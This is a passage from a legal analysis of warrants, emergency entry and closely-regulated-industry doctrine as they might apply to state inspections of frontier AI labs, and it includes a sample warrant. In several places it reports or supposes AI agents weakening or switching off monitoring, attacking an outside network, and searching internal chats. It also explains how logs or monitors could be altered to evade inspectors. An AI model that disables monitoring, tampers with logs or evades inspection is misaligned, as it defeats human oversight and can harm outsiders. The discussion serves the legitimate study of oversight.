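The simplest fix is to inspect all five and use chance for other decisions. *Camara* supports this, because the Court accepted that the time since the last inspection can alone justify a warrant. A legislature could set the frequency, which would leave the agency even less discretion. Congress did so for mines, requiring at least four inspections a year for underground mines and two for surface mines. As Justia explains, the fixed number helped persuade the Supreme Court to uphold that statute in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981). *Dewey* involved warrantless inspections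 in a closely regulated industry, but a fixed schedule limits favoritism just as well with a warrant.

A workable plan might give each developer above the statutory threshold one routine visit in each half of the year. An official outside the inspection unit would use a computer to pick the week at random, and nobody would tell the developer. In each half, the computer would also pick one of the five developers at random for a second visit, so that no company could assume its first visit was its last. That makes 12 visits a year, with no developer receiving more than four. For each visit, the computer would randomly pick three of the developer's internal systems, giving double weight to any that can start training runs, edit logs or change monitoring.

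It also picks the dates whose logs inspectors will check. Suppose someone altered the logs on nine days of a 184-day half-year, and inspectors can recognize an altered day when they examine it. If they check 30 days at random, they have about an 81 percent chance of including at least one of the nine. The company keeps most of its logs private, and anyone considering such edits still faces a high chance of being caught. Random selection is much more useful for choosing dates than for choosing the company.

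A court is unlikely to object to the weighting, since *Barlow's* allows risk-based criteria. The chemical weapons act uses a lottery only for its lower-risk plants, which software selects based on geographic spread and what inspectors know about each plant. For private facilities that handle the most dangerous chemicals, the amount of inspection depends on the risk and may not exceed what that risk reasonably requires. Frontier developers are much more like this second group, and an AI law could include the same limit.

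The agency should avoid a general rule that fits only one company. A plan to visit "any developer that reported an incident last year" is worded neutrally, but if only one developer reported an incident, a judge would probably see it as an investigation of that developer. In that case, the agency should rely openly on specific evidence and accept the narrower scope that *Mar-Jac* requires. Choosing developers by their incident reports would also discourage honest reporting, since a developer could avoid the extra visit by reporting nothing.

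### A sample warrant

The application in *Barlow's* claimed that the visit was part of an inspection program but never described the program or explained why the company fell within it. The resulting order covered "all other things therein," including records, files and papers. The Court noted both problems, and added that care over scope is particularly important where documents are involved. Here is how a warrant under the plan above might avoid them:

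> The court authorizes the agency to inspect the developer's offices at [address] under section [number] of the Act. The attached affidavit describes the inspection plan and includes the record of the draw that selected this week, these systems and these dates.
>
> 1. Inspectors may enter between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. on three consecutive working days, starting on February 7, 8 or 9, 2028.
> 2. They may inspect the coding-agent platform, the service that monitors it and the log archive for both. They may examine logs only for the 30 dates in Annex A, all between July 1 and December 31, 2027.
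> 3. They may compare those logs with computing records for the same dates. They may watch an employee operate the systems and run the test tasks in Annex B on an isolated copy. The employee, not the inspector, will enter all commands. Inspectors may not install software or connect any device.
> 4. They may ask to speak privately with employees who maintain these systems. An employee may decline or bring a lawyer.
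> 5. They may copy log entries that indicate missing records, altered records or disabled monitoring, and the entries from the ten minutes before and after each one. They may not copy model weights, source code, training data or customer data.
> 6. The developer will receive a duplicate of everything copied. If it objects to a copy before the inspectors leave, they must seal that copy until the court rules on the objection.
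> 7. Only the three inspectors named in Annex C may take part. The developer's staff may accompany them.
>
> Once it receives this warrant, the developer must keep the records described in paragraph 2 unaltered until the inspection ends or the court quashes the warrant.

The ban on copying source code could hinder the inspection if the fault is in the code. Inspectors could then return to the judge with their findings and ask for a second warrant, which is slower but easier to defend than broad permission at the start. Under paragraph 3, an employee at the keyboard could also steer inspectors away from a problem. The agency can reduce that risk by choosing the test tasks itself and having its own engineer watch every command.

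Location may be harder to solve, because a state judge's warrant generally covers only property in that state and the developer's servers may be elsewhere. The sample has employees bring up the records at an office inside the state, but no court appears to have decided whether that is enough. Some developers also do classified work for the federal government, so a state law would need some procedure for keeping inspectors without clearances away from classified systems. For comparison, the President can block a chemical weapons inspection that might threaten national security.

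The last paragraph of the warrant is there because a developer may go to court instead of letting inspectors in. Mar-Jac filed an emergency motion to quash soon after the magistrate judge issued the warrant on April 1, 2016. The district judge ruled in November, and the appeal lasted until October 2018. OSHA could have applied for a narrower warrant in the meantime but never did. An *ex parte* warrant lets an agency arrive unannounced, but a developer with good lawyers can remove much of the advantage of surprise within hours. Preserving the logs saves at least the written evidence, though nobody can preserve what a live system would have done that day. A legislature should require courts to hear these motions within days.

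If the developer defies the warrant, the agency should go back to the court rather than break in. In *Camara*, the Court observed that most cities authorized inspectors to enter but not to force their way in, and it saw no reason to change that. The nuclear law instead imposes civil penalties of up to $25,000 a day for obstructing access. A frontier developer would hardly notice that amount, so an AI law would need larger fines.

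### Emergency entry

Officials may enter without a warrant when waiting for one would be dangerous. *Camara* preserved this power and cited older cases in which courts had let officials act quickly against threats to health by seizing spoiled food, quarantining people and destroying tubercular cattle.

Fire cases show when investigators need an administrative warrant and when they need a criminal one. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Supreme Court held that firefighters need no warrant to enter a burning building and may seize evidence of the cause that they see in plain view. Investigators who had to stop because of darkness, steam and smoke could return at daylight without a warrant. Later visits to find the cause required an administrative warrant, and investigators who had probable cause to suspect arson and wanted more evidence for a prosecution needed a criminal warrant. In *Michigan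 v. Clifford* (1984), investigators should have had a warrant before they began searching a home at 1:30 p.m., because the fire had been out since 7 a.m. and the emergency was over.

An AI emergency would probably have to resemble a fire to justify entry without a warrant. Suppose an agent is attacking a hospital's network from a developer's servers, and nobody at the company will answer the phone or shut the agent down. Officials could very likely enter to stop the attack. They could note whatever was on the screens while there, but they could not stay to read six months of logs. Once someone had shut down the agent, officials would need a warrant or a subpoena to investigate why the attack happened.

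A general belief that frontier models are dangerous would not be enough to show an emergency, because it would justify entry at any time. Delay also weakens a claim of emergency. In *Camara*, the Court treated the inspectors' three trips as a sign that there was no emergency. An AI agency that had spent two weeks negotiating for a visit would have the same difficulty. It would also have to explain why it could not reach a judge by telephone, since that often takes less time than assembling a team of engineers.

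In most emergencies, officials should call the company before doing anything else. The developer's staff know how to stop their agents, and a state inspector who unplugs machines could make things worse or destroy evidence. OSHA generally forbids advance notice of its inspections, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) makes an exception for apparent imminent danger, so that the employer can remove the danger as quickly as possible.

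The law implementing the Additional Protocol lets officials enter without consent or a warrant when the Protocol requires access on two hours' notice or less, but only "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment." This clause protects the statute from a facial challenge, but inspectors can't tell from it when they may enter. An AI law should spell out the conditions for emergency entry. It could require a senior official to record what immediate danger to life or critical systems exists, why the developer cannot or will not stop it, and why there is no time to reach a judge. Officials could then do only what is necessary to end the danger, and would have to leave when it ended and report to a judge within 24 hours.

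## Whether AI developers are a closely regulated industry

Outside an emergency, an agency's main argument for entering a lab without a warrant or consent is that frontier AI development is a closely regulated industry. If a court agrees, the developer also loses the right to pre-compliance review, but the agency must still pass *Burger*'s three-part test. Without that status, a warrantless inspection power will almost certainly fail.

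### From liquor to hotels

The Tenth Circuit's *Johnson v. Smith* (2024) traces the category of closely regulated industries to *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970). A federal tax agent who was a guest at a New York caterer's party noticed a possible liquor violation. Agents later returned, and when the company's president refused to unlock the storeroom, one of them broke the lock and took bottles they suspected had been illegally refilled. The Supreme Court ruled for the caterer because Congress had made it an offense to turn an inspector away but had not authorized forced entry. The Court still accepted that liquor inspectors needed no warrant. English and colonial laws had allowed such inspections, and in 1791, the year the states ratified the Fourth Amendment, Congress let officials inspect distillers and liquor importers without a warrant.

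History mattered much less in *United States v. Biswell* (1972). A police officer and a Treasury agent asked to see the locked gun storeroom of a pawnshop operator who had a federal license to sell sporting weapons. The agent found two sawed-off rifles there that the license did not cover. The Supreme Court acknowledged that gun regulation had a shorter history than liquor regulation, but it upheld the search because inspections were crucial to controlling the gun trade and a warrant requirement could easily frustrate them. The Court also reasoned that dealers who accept a federal license know they will be subject to inspection, and it noted that every dealer received a copy of the relevant laws each year.

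In *Barlow's*, the government argued that federal wage and hour rules already made nearly every employer closely regulated. The Court rejected this argument because rules that apply to almost everyone do not single out a business for inspection.

The most helpful passage for an AI regulator is in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case. A stone-quarry operator argued that quarries had no long tradition of regulation, since federal law had covered them only since 1966. The Court answered that history could not be the only test, because the government could then never inspect a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, without a warrant. The New York junkyard statute in *Burger*, decided six years later, was less than ten years old, and its inspection clause had been in effect for only three. The Court treated junkyards as a new branch of the old trade in secondhand goods, where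 city law had allowed warrantless inspections for at least 140 years. It also counted 38 similar state laws.

In *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected Los Angeles's argument that hotels belong with the four industries recognized as closely regulated. The majority reasoned that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a comparable risk to the public. Hotels had to hold a license, collect taxes, post their rates and keep their rooms clean, but the Court called these rules a "hodgepodge" that hardly set hotels apart from other businesses. If such rules were enough, it said, a narrow exception would "swallow the rule." Old laws requiring innkeepers to accept paying guests did not support the city's argument either, because they had nothing to do with searches. Google, which now trains frontier models, had filed a brief arguing that the exception did not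 apply.

### What courts look for

Judges consider a business's history of oversight, how heavily it is regulated and the danger it poses. All three bear on notice, meaning whether someone entering the business "cannot help but be aware" that inspectors will visit. The Supreme Court has never said how much weight each factor carries, and lower courts apply them differently.

The circuits also disagree on what kind of history counts. The Ninth Circuit looks at how long the government has regulated the industry in any way, and thirty years of regulation helped make massage a closely regulated industry in California. The Tenth Circuit looks for a history of warrantless inspections, but it gave little weight to thirty-three years of them in a case about boarding and training dogs in Kansas.

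How densely an industry is regulated depends on whether the rules are specific to it and how far they reach into its daily work, not just on their length. Landmark Legal Foundation (2026), a group that wants the Supreme Court to narrow the exception, points out that the Court counted a licensing requirement toward closely regulated status in *Burger* but dismissed one in *Patel*. The two decisions can be reconciled because the junkyard rules in *Burger* also required dealers to record every vehicle and part that passed through, but the Court never explained where the line is.

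Danger became more important after *Patel*, but the appeals courts disagree about how much it matters. The Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat it as one factor among several, while the Eighth Circuit seems to require it. Under the majority view, an industry can qualify as closely regulated without being dangerous, as precious-metal dealers did in the Sixth Circuit. That court still struck down a power to inspect all the dealers' books, partly because only one dealer in three years had refused an inspector.

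Courts often look to other jurisdictions to decide whether an industry had notice that it could be inspected without a warrant. If the federal government or most states inspect an industry without warrants, its members can expect the same treatment. This is only rough evidence, and it is more reliable for a trade with thousands of small operators than for one with a few national companies.

The Supreme Court could have resolved these disagreements in the Maine lobster-boat case, but it declined to hear the case on October 5, 2026, as Whittle (2026) reported in *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so the disagreements remain.

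### Massage businesses, dog kennels and charter boats

Phillip Killgore ran a massage center in South El Monte, California, under a city permit with 16 conditions, one of which required him to allow two inspections a year. He alleged that city officials entered three times in February 2018 without consent or a court order and searched areas closed to the public. The city later revoked his permit. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of his lawsuit in *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021) and called massage a "textbook" example of a closely regulated industry. State law dictated who could give a massage, what they could wear and which parts of the body they could touch. A California court had also found in 1985 that the industry was pervasively regulated.

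Killgore argued that *Patel* barred courts from adding new industries to the list of closely regulated ones. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, reading *Patel* as a decision about hotels, where guests have long had strong privacy rights. It noted that other appeals courts had continued to recognize closely regulated industries since 2015. Its own list already included commercial fishing, trucking, veterinary drugs and family daycare homes. The court did not ask whether massage was dangerous when deciding whether the industry was closely regulated, and it counted the city's inspection rules as part of the evidence that it was.

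*Killgore* covers only California massage businesses. In *Vondra v. City of Billings* (2025), an unpublished decision, the Ninth Circuit also treated Montana's massage businesses as closely regulated because Montana had regulated them in a similar way. The same line of work can therefore be closely regulated in one state but not in another.

The Tenth Circuit was much stricter with Kansas. Scott Johnson trains other people's bird dogs at the homestead he shares with his wife. Kansas law let inspectors visit without notice or a warrant, and treated his acceptance of a license as consent. A trial judge dismissed the couple's lawsuit, but the appeals court revived the Fourth Amendment claims in June 2024. It found that 34 states regulated pet businesses in some form, but only nine allowed unannounced, warrantless inspections of boarding or training kennels for reasons other than a first license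 or a complaint. Dog owners also had their own reasons to watch how a trainer treated their animals.

Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled for the couple after a trial in June 2025 (*Johnson v. Smith*, 2025, published on animallaw.info). She found that Kansas's detailed rules for kennels favored the state, but that history, other states' laws and the lack of danger counted against it. Kansas pointed to the recent growth of kennels to argue that they were a new and emerging industry, but Vratil said that the relevant date was 1991, when regulation began. The state conceded that running a kennel was not inherently dangerous, and its attorney general's office and livestock commissioner had seen no need to regulate boarding kennels at the time.

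Vratil permanently barred routine surprise inspections of these kennels without a warrant. She also barred Kansas from requiring consent to such inspections for license renewal. The state's agriculture department said it respected the decision and was complying, according to Farm Journal's *Warrantless Searches of Private Homesteads by State Officials Ruled Unconstitutional*. Inspectors can still use warrants, respond to complaints and inspect other kinds of pet businesses.

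In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Co. v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2023), the Fifth Circuit declined to treat charter fishing as a closely regulated industry. A federal rule required charter boats to carry devices that reported their location to the government. The trial judge had upheld the rule because fishing in general was closely regulated. The appeals court held that the judge had defined the industry too broadly. Federal law distinguished charter boats from other fishing boats, and charters accounted for a tiny share of the catch. Overfishing by the wider industry did not show that charter boats posed a danger to anyone.

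In *Zadeh*, the Texas case about the doctor's patient records, the same court had declined to treat medicine as a closely regulated industry. Doctors need licenses, follow detailed rules and can kill people by mistake, but medicine had no tradition of warrantless inspection, and patients expect confidentiality. *Zadeh* would help a developer because it shows that a dangerous, heavily regulated profession can keep its ordinary protection against warrantless searches.

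### The arguments for including AI

A regulator's best argument is the risk of catastrophe. *Dewey* referred to industries with enormous "potential" safety problems, so a government need not wait for a disaster. The Tenth Circuit went further in *Johnson*, writing that a new industry posing a substantial new threat could qualify as closely regulated even with no history of regulation. The frontier AI statutes address harms on that scale.

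A developer would answer that a statutory definition does not prove a danger. When Congress regulated mines, it knew that mining was one of the country's most hazardous industries. Nobody has reported a death from internal model use, and the 2026 incidents, however alarming, mostly damaged computer systems and trust. The doubts of Kansas officials helped the kennel owners, so a developer could also cite President Trump's call for self-policing.

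The regulator still has the stronger argument, at least for internal use. In *Patel*, Justice Scalia's dissent described smugglers and traffickers who used motels as prisons, but the majority did not regard crimes by guests as a danger inherent in running a hotel. A developer could make the same distinction about customers who misuse a released model. That distinction is much less persuasive when the developer's own AI agents attack outsiders or switch off monitoring during ordinary work, because those risks come from the business itself, as a cave-in does from mining. Internal use also lacks the private oversight that helped the kennels, since customers do not see how the lab runs its models. A court would want evidence, though, and developers hold most of it.

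The growing number of AI statutes is weaker support for treating AI developers as closely regulated. Only three states have frontier AI laws, and none of those laws authorizes inspections. By comparison, 38 states regulated junkyards, and the Tenth Circuit considered nine states with kennel inspections too few.

A regulator could reply that counting states makes little sense for this industry. A kennel owner in Kansas might never learn what Connecticut requires, but a frontier developer headquartered in San Francisco certainly knows California law. If most of its rivals are there too, one statute gives notice to most of the industry, and a federal law would reach all of it. This is a sensible answer to the small number of states, but it does not overcome the lack of any inspection provision, because the three laws give developers notice only that they must write reports.

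Regulators might also argue that frontier developers are few and sophisticated. These developers employ lawyers who follow proposed legislation, and several have let federal evaluators test their models for years. Their decision to enter the business is at least as deliberate as a pawnbroker's decision to sell guns.

An AI developer's sophistication makes notice more effective, but only if there are requirements to give notice of. Federal testing depends on companies' agreement, and a company that has always been free to refuse has little reason to expect inspections without its consent. The small number of firms also weakens the government's case at the later three-part test, because seeking a warrant for each would be little trouble. It would mainly help with the concern about scope in Patel, since an exception for a handful of companies leaves the rule intact for everyone else.

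### The arguments against

The oldest of the three state laws has been in force for less than a year, so no court would treat AI as closely regulated, like liquor, on history alone. *Burger* does not solve this problem, because frontier AI is not a new branch of a closely regulated trade. The industries most similar to it, software and computing, have never had that status.

But a short history of regulation weakens the case for treating AI as closely regulated less than it did for kennels. Judge Vratil asked whether the industry was new when the state began to regulate it, and frontier AI plainly was. In *Free Speech Coalition*, the Third Circuit doubted that the government could make an industry closely regulated by ordering inspections, particularly if the industry had existed long before the law. Both points favor authorizing inspections early, because states that wait 20 years will face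 an established industry that has always operated without them.

The strongest objection today is that current laws mostly require disclosure. In *Johnson*, the Tenth Circuit said that closely regulated status depends on how far the rules necessarily intrude on privacy, and a duty to send a summary intrudes very little. Shortly before Illinois's bill passed, the law firm Akerman described it as "intentionally modest." Legislators chose modest laws partly to win support from the industry and its allies, and a developer could fairly say that it accepted only those terms.

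The best response is that the disclosures concern the same activity an inspector would examine, and that Illinois's audits will get companies used to letting outsiders check their work. But the auditors are private firms. If anything, Illinois's choice suggests that it considered outside checking and decided to keep its own officials out.

A developer would also object that AI is a general-purpose technology. Banks, hospitals and schools all use it, so if "the AI industry" were closely regulated, inspectors could follow the software almost anywhere. But nobody needs to define the industry that broadly, and under *Mexican Gulf Fishing* a court would not allow such a broad definition. The statutes already single out companies that train models above a high computing threshold.

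A narrower version of the objection, which is harder to answer, is that inspecting a developer's internal models could expose much more than the goods the law regulates. In *Barlow's*, the Court said that owners in closely regulated industries have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their "stock," which for a liquor dealer meant bottles. A developer's internal models write its code, draft its plans and search its staff's messages, so an inspector who can read everything a model did can read much of what the company did. Courts have also let inspectors examine business records, including gun dealers' books, but those records tracked the regulated goods. A judge might allow inspection of a log showing when an agent changed a monitor, but not of the conversation in which an engineer used the agent to plan next year's research.

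In *Patel*, the Supreme Court warned against letting the exception for closely regulated industries swallow the rule. If published safety plans and incident reports made an industry closely regulated, many industries with heavier duties, such as banking and car manufacturing, would also qualify. The regulator can reply that the exception covers only dangerous industries, and that lower courts have already extended it well beyond the original four. That trend may not last. Landmark cites a count of more than twenty such decisions, including one about taxidermy, as evidence that the exception has grown too large, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Wheely USA Inc. v. New York Second Circuit* argues that a trial judge read it too broadly.

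### Whether a dense statute can create the status

Legislatures have made industries closely regulated before, or come close to it. New York's junkyard statute was only a few years old in *Burger*, and California tightened its massage rules four years before the searches in *Killgore*. In both cases the same or a related trade had been regulated earlier, but most of the detail that impressed the courts was new.

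The obvious objection is circularity, since a state could pass a law ordering inspections, announce that every owner now expects them and conclude that nobody's privacy suffers. Milito and colleagues write in the lobster-boat case that the Amendment's protections "cannot weaken as regulation expands." The Court in *Patel* remarked that Los Angeles had wisely not argued that its inspection ordinance itself made hotels closely regulated. The Tenth Circuit treated that remark as a rule and disregarded the inspection provision when it assessed how heavily Kansas regulated kennels. The Ninth Circuit was less careful to exclude inspection clauses in *Killgore*, but the massage rules would have been extensive without them.

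Drafters can apply the Tenth Circuit's approach by asking whether the statute, without its inspection clause, would lead a developer to expect official visits. If California added a sentence to SB 53 allowing officials to enter any large developer's offices during business hours, the rest of the law would still lead a developer to expect letters from the state and perhaps a lawsuit, but not inspectors.

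A licensing law could set out how a developer must operate. The company would need a license before training or running a model above the threshold. It would have to keep logs in a fixed format, store model weights under specified security and staff a monitoring desk at all hours. It could not let a model change its own training pipeline without a named engineer's approval. Even without its inspection clause, the law would govern the lab's daily work much as safety rules govern a mine, where owners know that someone will come to check.

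Dense regulation would not be enough by itself. Kansas met that part of the test and still lost. An AI law would need strong evidence of danger to make up for its short history, so the legislature should hold hearings and record specific findings about incidents in internal use. In *Biswell*, the Court relied on findings by Congress. In *Dewey*, it was willing to presume that stone quarries were dangerous because Congress had deliberately included them in a law aimed at dangerous work, and it also gave weight to state findings in *Burger*. A bare declaration that AI is "closely regulated" would add almost nothing, since courts decide that question for themselves.

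A clause deeming license holders to have consented to inspections would not fix a constitutionally weak law. The Kansas ruling suggests that the state cannot make a license depend on accepting unreasonable inspections, and the agency does not need the clause to conduct reasonable ones.

Detailed operating rules for AI labs would also have to be good policy in their own right, because avoiding a few warrant applications a year is not reason enough to impose them. The rules may become outdated quickly, since a required log format or approval step could make little sense two generations of models later.

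### An industry or an activity

Courts usually speak of closely regulated industries, but the earliest cases concerned one part of a larger business. Colonnade was a caterer that served liquor, and nobody suggested that catering itself was closely regulated. The pawnbroker in *Biswell* dealt in guns but presumably also sold goods that the gun laws did not cover. The important facts were that each had chosen to deal in a closely regulated product and that the inspectors wanted to see the room where it was kept.

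In a more recent case, *Calzone v. Olson* (2019), a Missouri rancher challenged roadside inspections of his dump truck. He used the truck only for his ranch and was exempt from many trucking rules. The Eighth Circuit held that he was still part of the closely regulated trucking industry, because rules on weight, licensing and safety applied to him and an overweight truck damages a road whoever owns it. In practice, he was covered because he drove a heavy truck on public highways.

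Training a model above a computing threshold could work in a similar way. The threshold is clear, a company knows in advance that it will cross it, and the law would treat a specialist lab the same as a large company with many other products. This approach would also limit inspectors at a company like Google to the frontier models and the systems that run them, excluding the advertising business.

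A law about internal use should define the regulated activity as training *or operating* a model above the threshold, because a company may use a model internally for a year after training ends. The operating rules should be extensive enough to justify closely regulated status without relying on the training rules. Otherwise, a court that follows *Mexican Gulf Fishing* could find that the state had closely regulated training but hardly regulated use.

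*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) argues that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This may be the better way to decide who has to comply, because a compute threshold can miss a capable model trained with less compute. However, it is a poor basis for deciding what officials may search without a warrant, because it would open the whole company to such searches. A statute can use the company's size to determine which developers are covered and the regulated activity to determine which rooms, systems and records inspectors may examine.

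### How a court would probably rule

The question would reach a court only if a legislature authorized warrantless inspection. If a state added that power to a disclosure law similar to existing ones, a court would very probably refuse to treat AI developers as closely regulated, and the government would have roughly a one in ten chance of winning on this point. Danger is the only factor that clearly favors the government, and most appeals courts that have considered the matter treat danger as one factor among several. The Ninth Circuit would be the most receptive, but its decision in *Killgore* relied on detailed rules and decades of regulation, which AI lacks.

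Courts would be much more likely to treat AI developers as a closely regulated industry under a licensing law with detailed operating rules. If Congress passed such a law, with findings about specific incidents and a definition limited to training or operating frontier models, the chance might be slightly better than even. *Dewey* would support it directly, every developer would have notice, and the small number of states would no longer matter. A single state's licensing law would have perhaps a one-in-three chance, a little more in the Ninth Circuit and less in the Tenth. These figures are judgments from analogy, and a serious accident caused by an internal model would raise all of them.

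It is hard to predict how the Supreme Court would rule. Of the five justices in the *Patel* majority, only Sotomayor and Kagan were still serving when the Court decided *Chatrie* in June 2026. Roberts and Thomas had joined Scalia's dissent in *Patel*, which would have counted hotels as closely regulated, so they may have some sympathy for a broader category. But a six-justice majority in *Chatrie* was wary of letting the government collect revealing digital records, and usage logs are revealing. If the Court took an AI case, it might well use it to rewrite the test. Landmark has suggested making danger the deciding factor, which would weaken the case for counting most of the industries that lower courts have added since 1987 as closely regulated, and could help an agency that regulates frontier AI.

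## Drafting a power to inspect without a warrant

Even if a court accepts that frontier AI developers are closely regulated, a warrantless inspection is constitutional only if the statute authorizing it also passes the three-part test. In *Patel*, the Supreme Court thought Los Angeles's ordinance would have failed that test even if hotels had been closely regulated.

### *Burger* and the three-part test

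The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987). At about noon on November 17, 1982, five officers from the New York City police's Auto Crimes Division entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn, where he took cars apart and sold the pieces. A state statute let police and motor vehicle officials inspect such yards during business hours. The officers asked for his license and his "police book," the record of vehicles and parts that the statute required him to keep. He had neither. They copied identification numbers from vehicles and parts in the yard, and a police computer check showed that some had been reported stolen. Prosecutors charged Burger with possessing stolen property and running an unregistered business. The state could not explain why the officers had chosen his yard.

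New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held that the statute violated the Fourth Amendment because its real purpose was to catch criminals. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, six to three. Justice Harry Blackmun's majority opinion set three conditions for a warrantless inspection of a closely regulated business:

1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business.
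2. Warrantless inspections must be necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The statute must be an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must tell the owner that the law authorizes the search and what the search covers, and it must limit inspectors' discretion through rules on time, place and scope.

New York's statute met all three requirements. Thieves stole more than 130,000 cars in the state in 1976, at a cost of over $225 million. Stolen parts moved through junkyards quickly, so inspectors had to arrive by surprise. They could visit only vehicle dismantlers and related businesses, only during business hours, and could examine only the required records and the vehicles and parts those records covered. The statute did not limit the number of visits, but Blackmun treated the lack of a limit as one factor among several.

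Justice William Brennan dissented, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall and, for the most part, by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor. He objected that no rule told officers which yards to choose or how often to return, so that during business hours it was "open season." If surprise mattered, he wrote, the police could get a warrant without telling the owner. He also argued, in a part O'Connor did not join, that the search had no administrative purpose. Burger had already broken every rule in the scheme by the time he admitted he had no license or police book, so a search could find only evidence of crime. The officers had also copied numbers from two items that were not car parts, a wheelchair and a walker.

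Blackmun replied that checking the yard still helped to trace stolen parts, and that a dealer should not escape inspection by keeping no records. The same reasoning would help an inspector facing an AI developer that had kept no logs. The Court left open whether the officers could lawfully examine the wheelchair and walker.

### How the mining law replaced a warrant

The statute that the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) is a safer model for a drafter than New York's junkyard statute. Justice Marshall wrote the majority opinion and Justice Brennan joined it, so a similar law would answer many of the objections they later made in *Burger*.

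In July 1978, a federal inspector returned to the Waukesha Lime and Stone Company's quarries in Wisconsin to see whether the company had corrected 25 violations. After about an hour, the company's president, Douglas Dewey, told him to stop and get a warrant. The government proposed a $1,000 penalty, sued for an order barring future refusals, and won eight to one in the Supreme Court.

The mining statute left inspectors little to decide. It required a minimum number of inspections of every mine each year, and additional inspections at irregular intervals of 5, 10 or 15 days for mines that produced explosive gases. Inspectors had to return where they had found violations, and had to come immediately if a miner reported a violation or an imminent danger. The safety standards were all in the statute or in published regulations. An operator could therefore know that inspectors would come and what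 they would check, but not on which day.

The statute also prohibited forced entry. If an operator refused, the government had to sue, and the operator could then argue that the inspection went beyond what the statute allowed or ask the judge to protect confidential information. In an earlier case, a court had ordered inspectors to keep a mine's trade secrets confidential.

This procedure has a practical advantage for the agency over a warrant, though the two may look similar. The court's order also covers later visits, whereas a company can contest each new warrant. Mar-Jac Poultry litigated a single warrant for more than two years. An AI statute could use the same procedure and require the judge to rule within a few days.

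Fixed visits do little good if the standards are vague. A rule that monitoring must be "adequate" lets each inspector decide what the law means. A better rule, which an engineer could follow and an inspector could check in an afternoon, would require monitoring to run whenever an AI agent can change production software, and would require the developer to log the reason for any interruption longer than five minutes.

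### Why a warrant might defeat the inspection

The government could easily prove a substantial interest in preventing mass casualties or loss of control. The statute should still name the failures that inspectors will look for, because a court cannot judge whether surprise inspections are necessary without knowing what they are meant to find. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes government approval of frontier models before training and release, and it lists unapproved deployment, including inside the company, among the main enforcement challenges. A licensing law would need a way to find models that developers run without permission.

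Necessity is the hardest condition for a law allowing warrantless AI inspections to meet. The risk of falsified registers did not save the ordinance in *Patel* because, according to Justia, every record-keeping rule carries the same risk. The Court also pointed to the alternative of *ex parte* warrants, as Justice Potter Stewart had in his *Dewey* dissent and Justice Brennan had in *Burger*.

The small number of developers also weakens the government's case for inspecting without a warrant. An agency that visited each of five developers four to six times a year would need only 20 to 30 warrants annually, whereas the Auto Crimes Division inspected five to ten businesses a day.

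The ease of altering logs does not solve this problem. An employee or AI agent with the right permissions can delete a line from an ordinary log in seconds, but the law can require storage that allows new entries and prevents changes to old ones. It can also require a digital fingerprint for each entry, calculated partly from the previous fingerprint, so that changing one entry breaks the chain of fingerprints from that point on. If someone outside the developer's control holds a recent fingerprint, nobody can rebuild the chain without detection. Logs protected this way will be the same next week, so officials have ample time to get a subpoena or a warrant.

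A duty to preserve logs therefore weakens the case for surprise visits to read them. Leaving the duty out to make the inspection power look more necessary would still be a mistake, because the agency needs intact logs whether or not it makes surprise visits. A developer's lawyers would also point out that the legislature had ignored an obvious and less intrusive solution.

Preservation protects only what the system recorded. A model running outside the logging system leaves no entries, and a false entry still gets a valid fingerprint. An engineer who hears that inspectors are in the lobby can switch a monitor back on or reduce an agent's permissions before the inspectors reach the room. The log might record the change, unless the logging itself was at fault. Conditions like these are much closer to the stolen parts in *Burger*, which could be gone the next day.

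Inspectors with an *ex parte* warrant could still catch such conditions, so the government needs a further reason to do without one. Its best argument is that short, repeated checks deter misconduct only if they happen on time, and each new warrant gives a developer another chance to delay them in court. The Court in *Dewey* deferred to Congress's judgment that a warrant requirement would undermine mine inspections, because operators could easily hide hazards if they had warning. A legislature regulating AI should therefore include findings on how quickly developers can change permissions and monitoring.

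If a court accepted that developers were closely regulated, it would probably uphold brief warrantless checks of live systems, although *Patel* makes this uncertain. It would probably reject a warrantless power to read months of logs, because the agency has other ways to get them.

### Limits on the visit

Inspectors in *Burger* could come only during business hours, but coding agents work through the night, when fewer people are watching them. A statute could allow an occasional night visit while the developer's monitoring desk has staff on duty. It should confine inspectors to the rooms where employees operate or monitor covered models. Some employees do this from home, but the statute should never let inspectors enter a home, since the developer can display the same settings at its office.

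Inspectors at the screen should check whether each running model has approval, whether monitoring is on, whether agents have only the permissions the developer approved, and whether recent log entries are intact. They can do all this without reading any prompts or outputs.

A random draw should set the dates of visits, as with routine visits under a warrant. The statute should state a minimum and maximum number of visits. An employee's complaint is different because it gives the agency specific evidence. The mining law requires an immediate inspection after such a complaint, but an AI agency could take the complaint to a judge and get a warrant.

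### Nuclear plants, pathogen laboratories and drug factories

Federal inspectors work inside nuclear plants every day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still plans to keep at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires plant owners to give inspectors a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear them. Under the rule in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections*, inspectors get "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular employees, once they have identified themselves and complied with security and safety controls. Employees may not tell others at the plant that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

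The ban on announcements would work well at an AI lab if it also covered internal chat systems. One of the OpenAI agents that weakened monitoring in October 2026 had been searching the company's chat history, so a message about inspectors might reach the agents under inspection.

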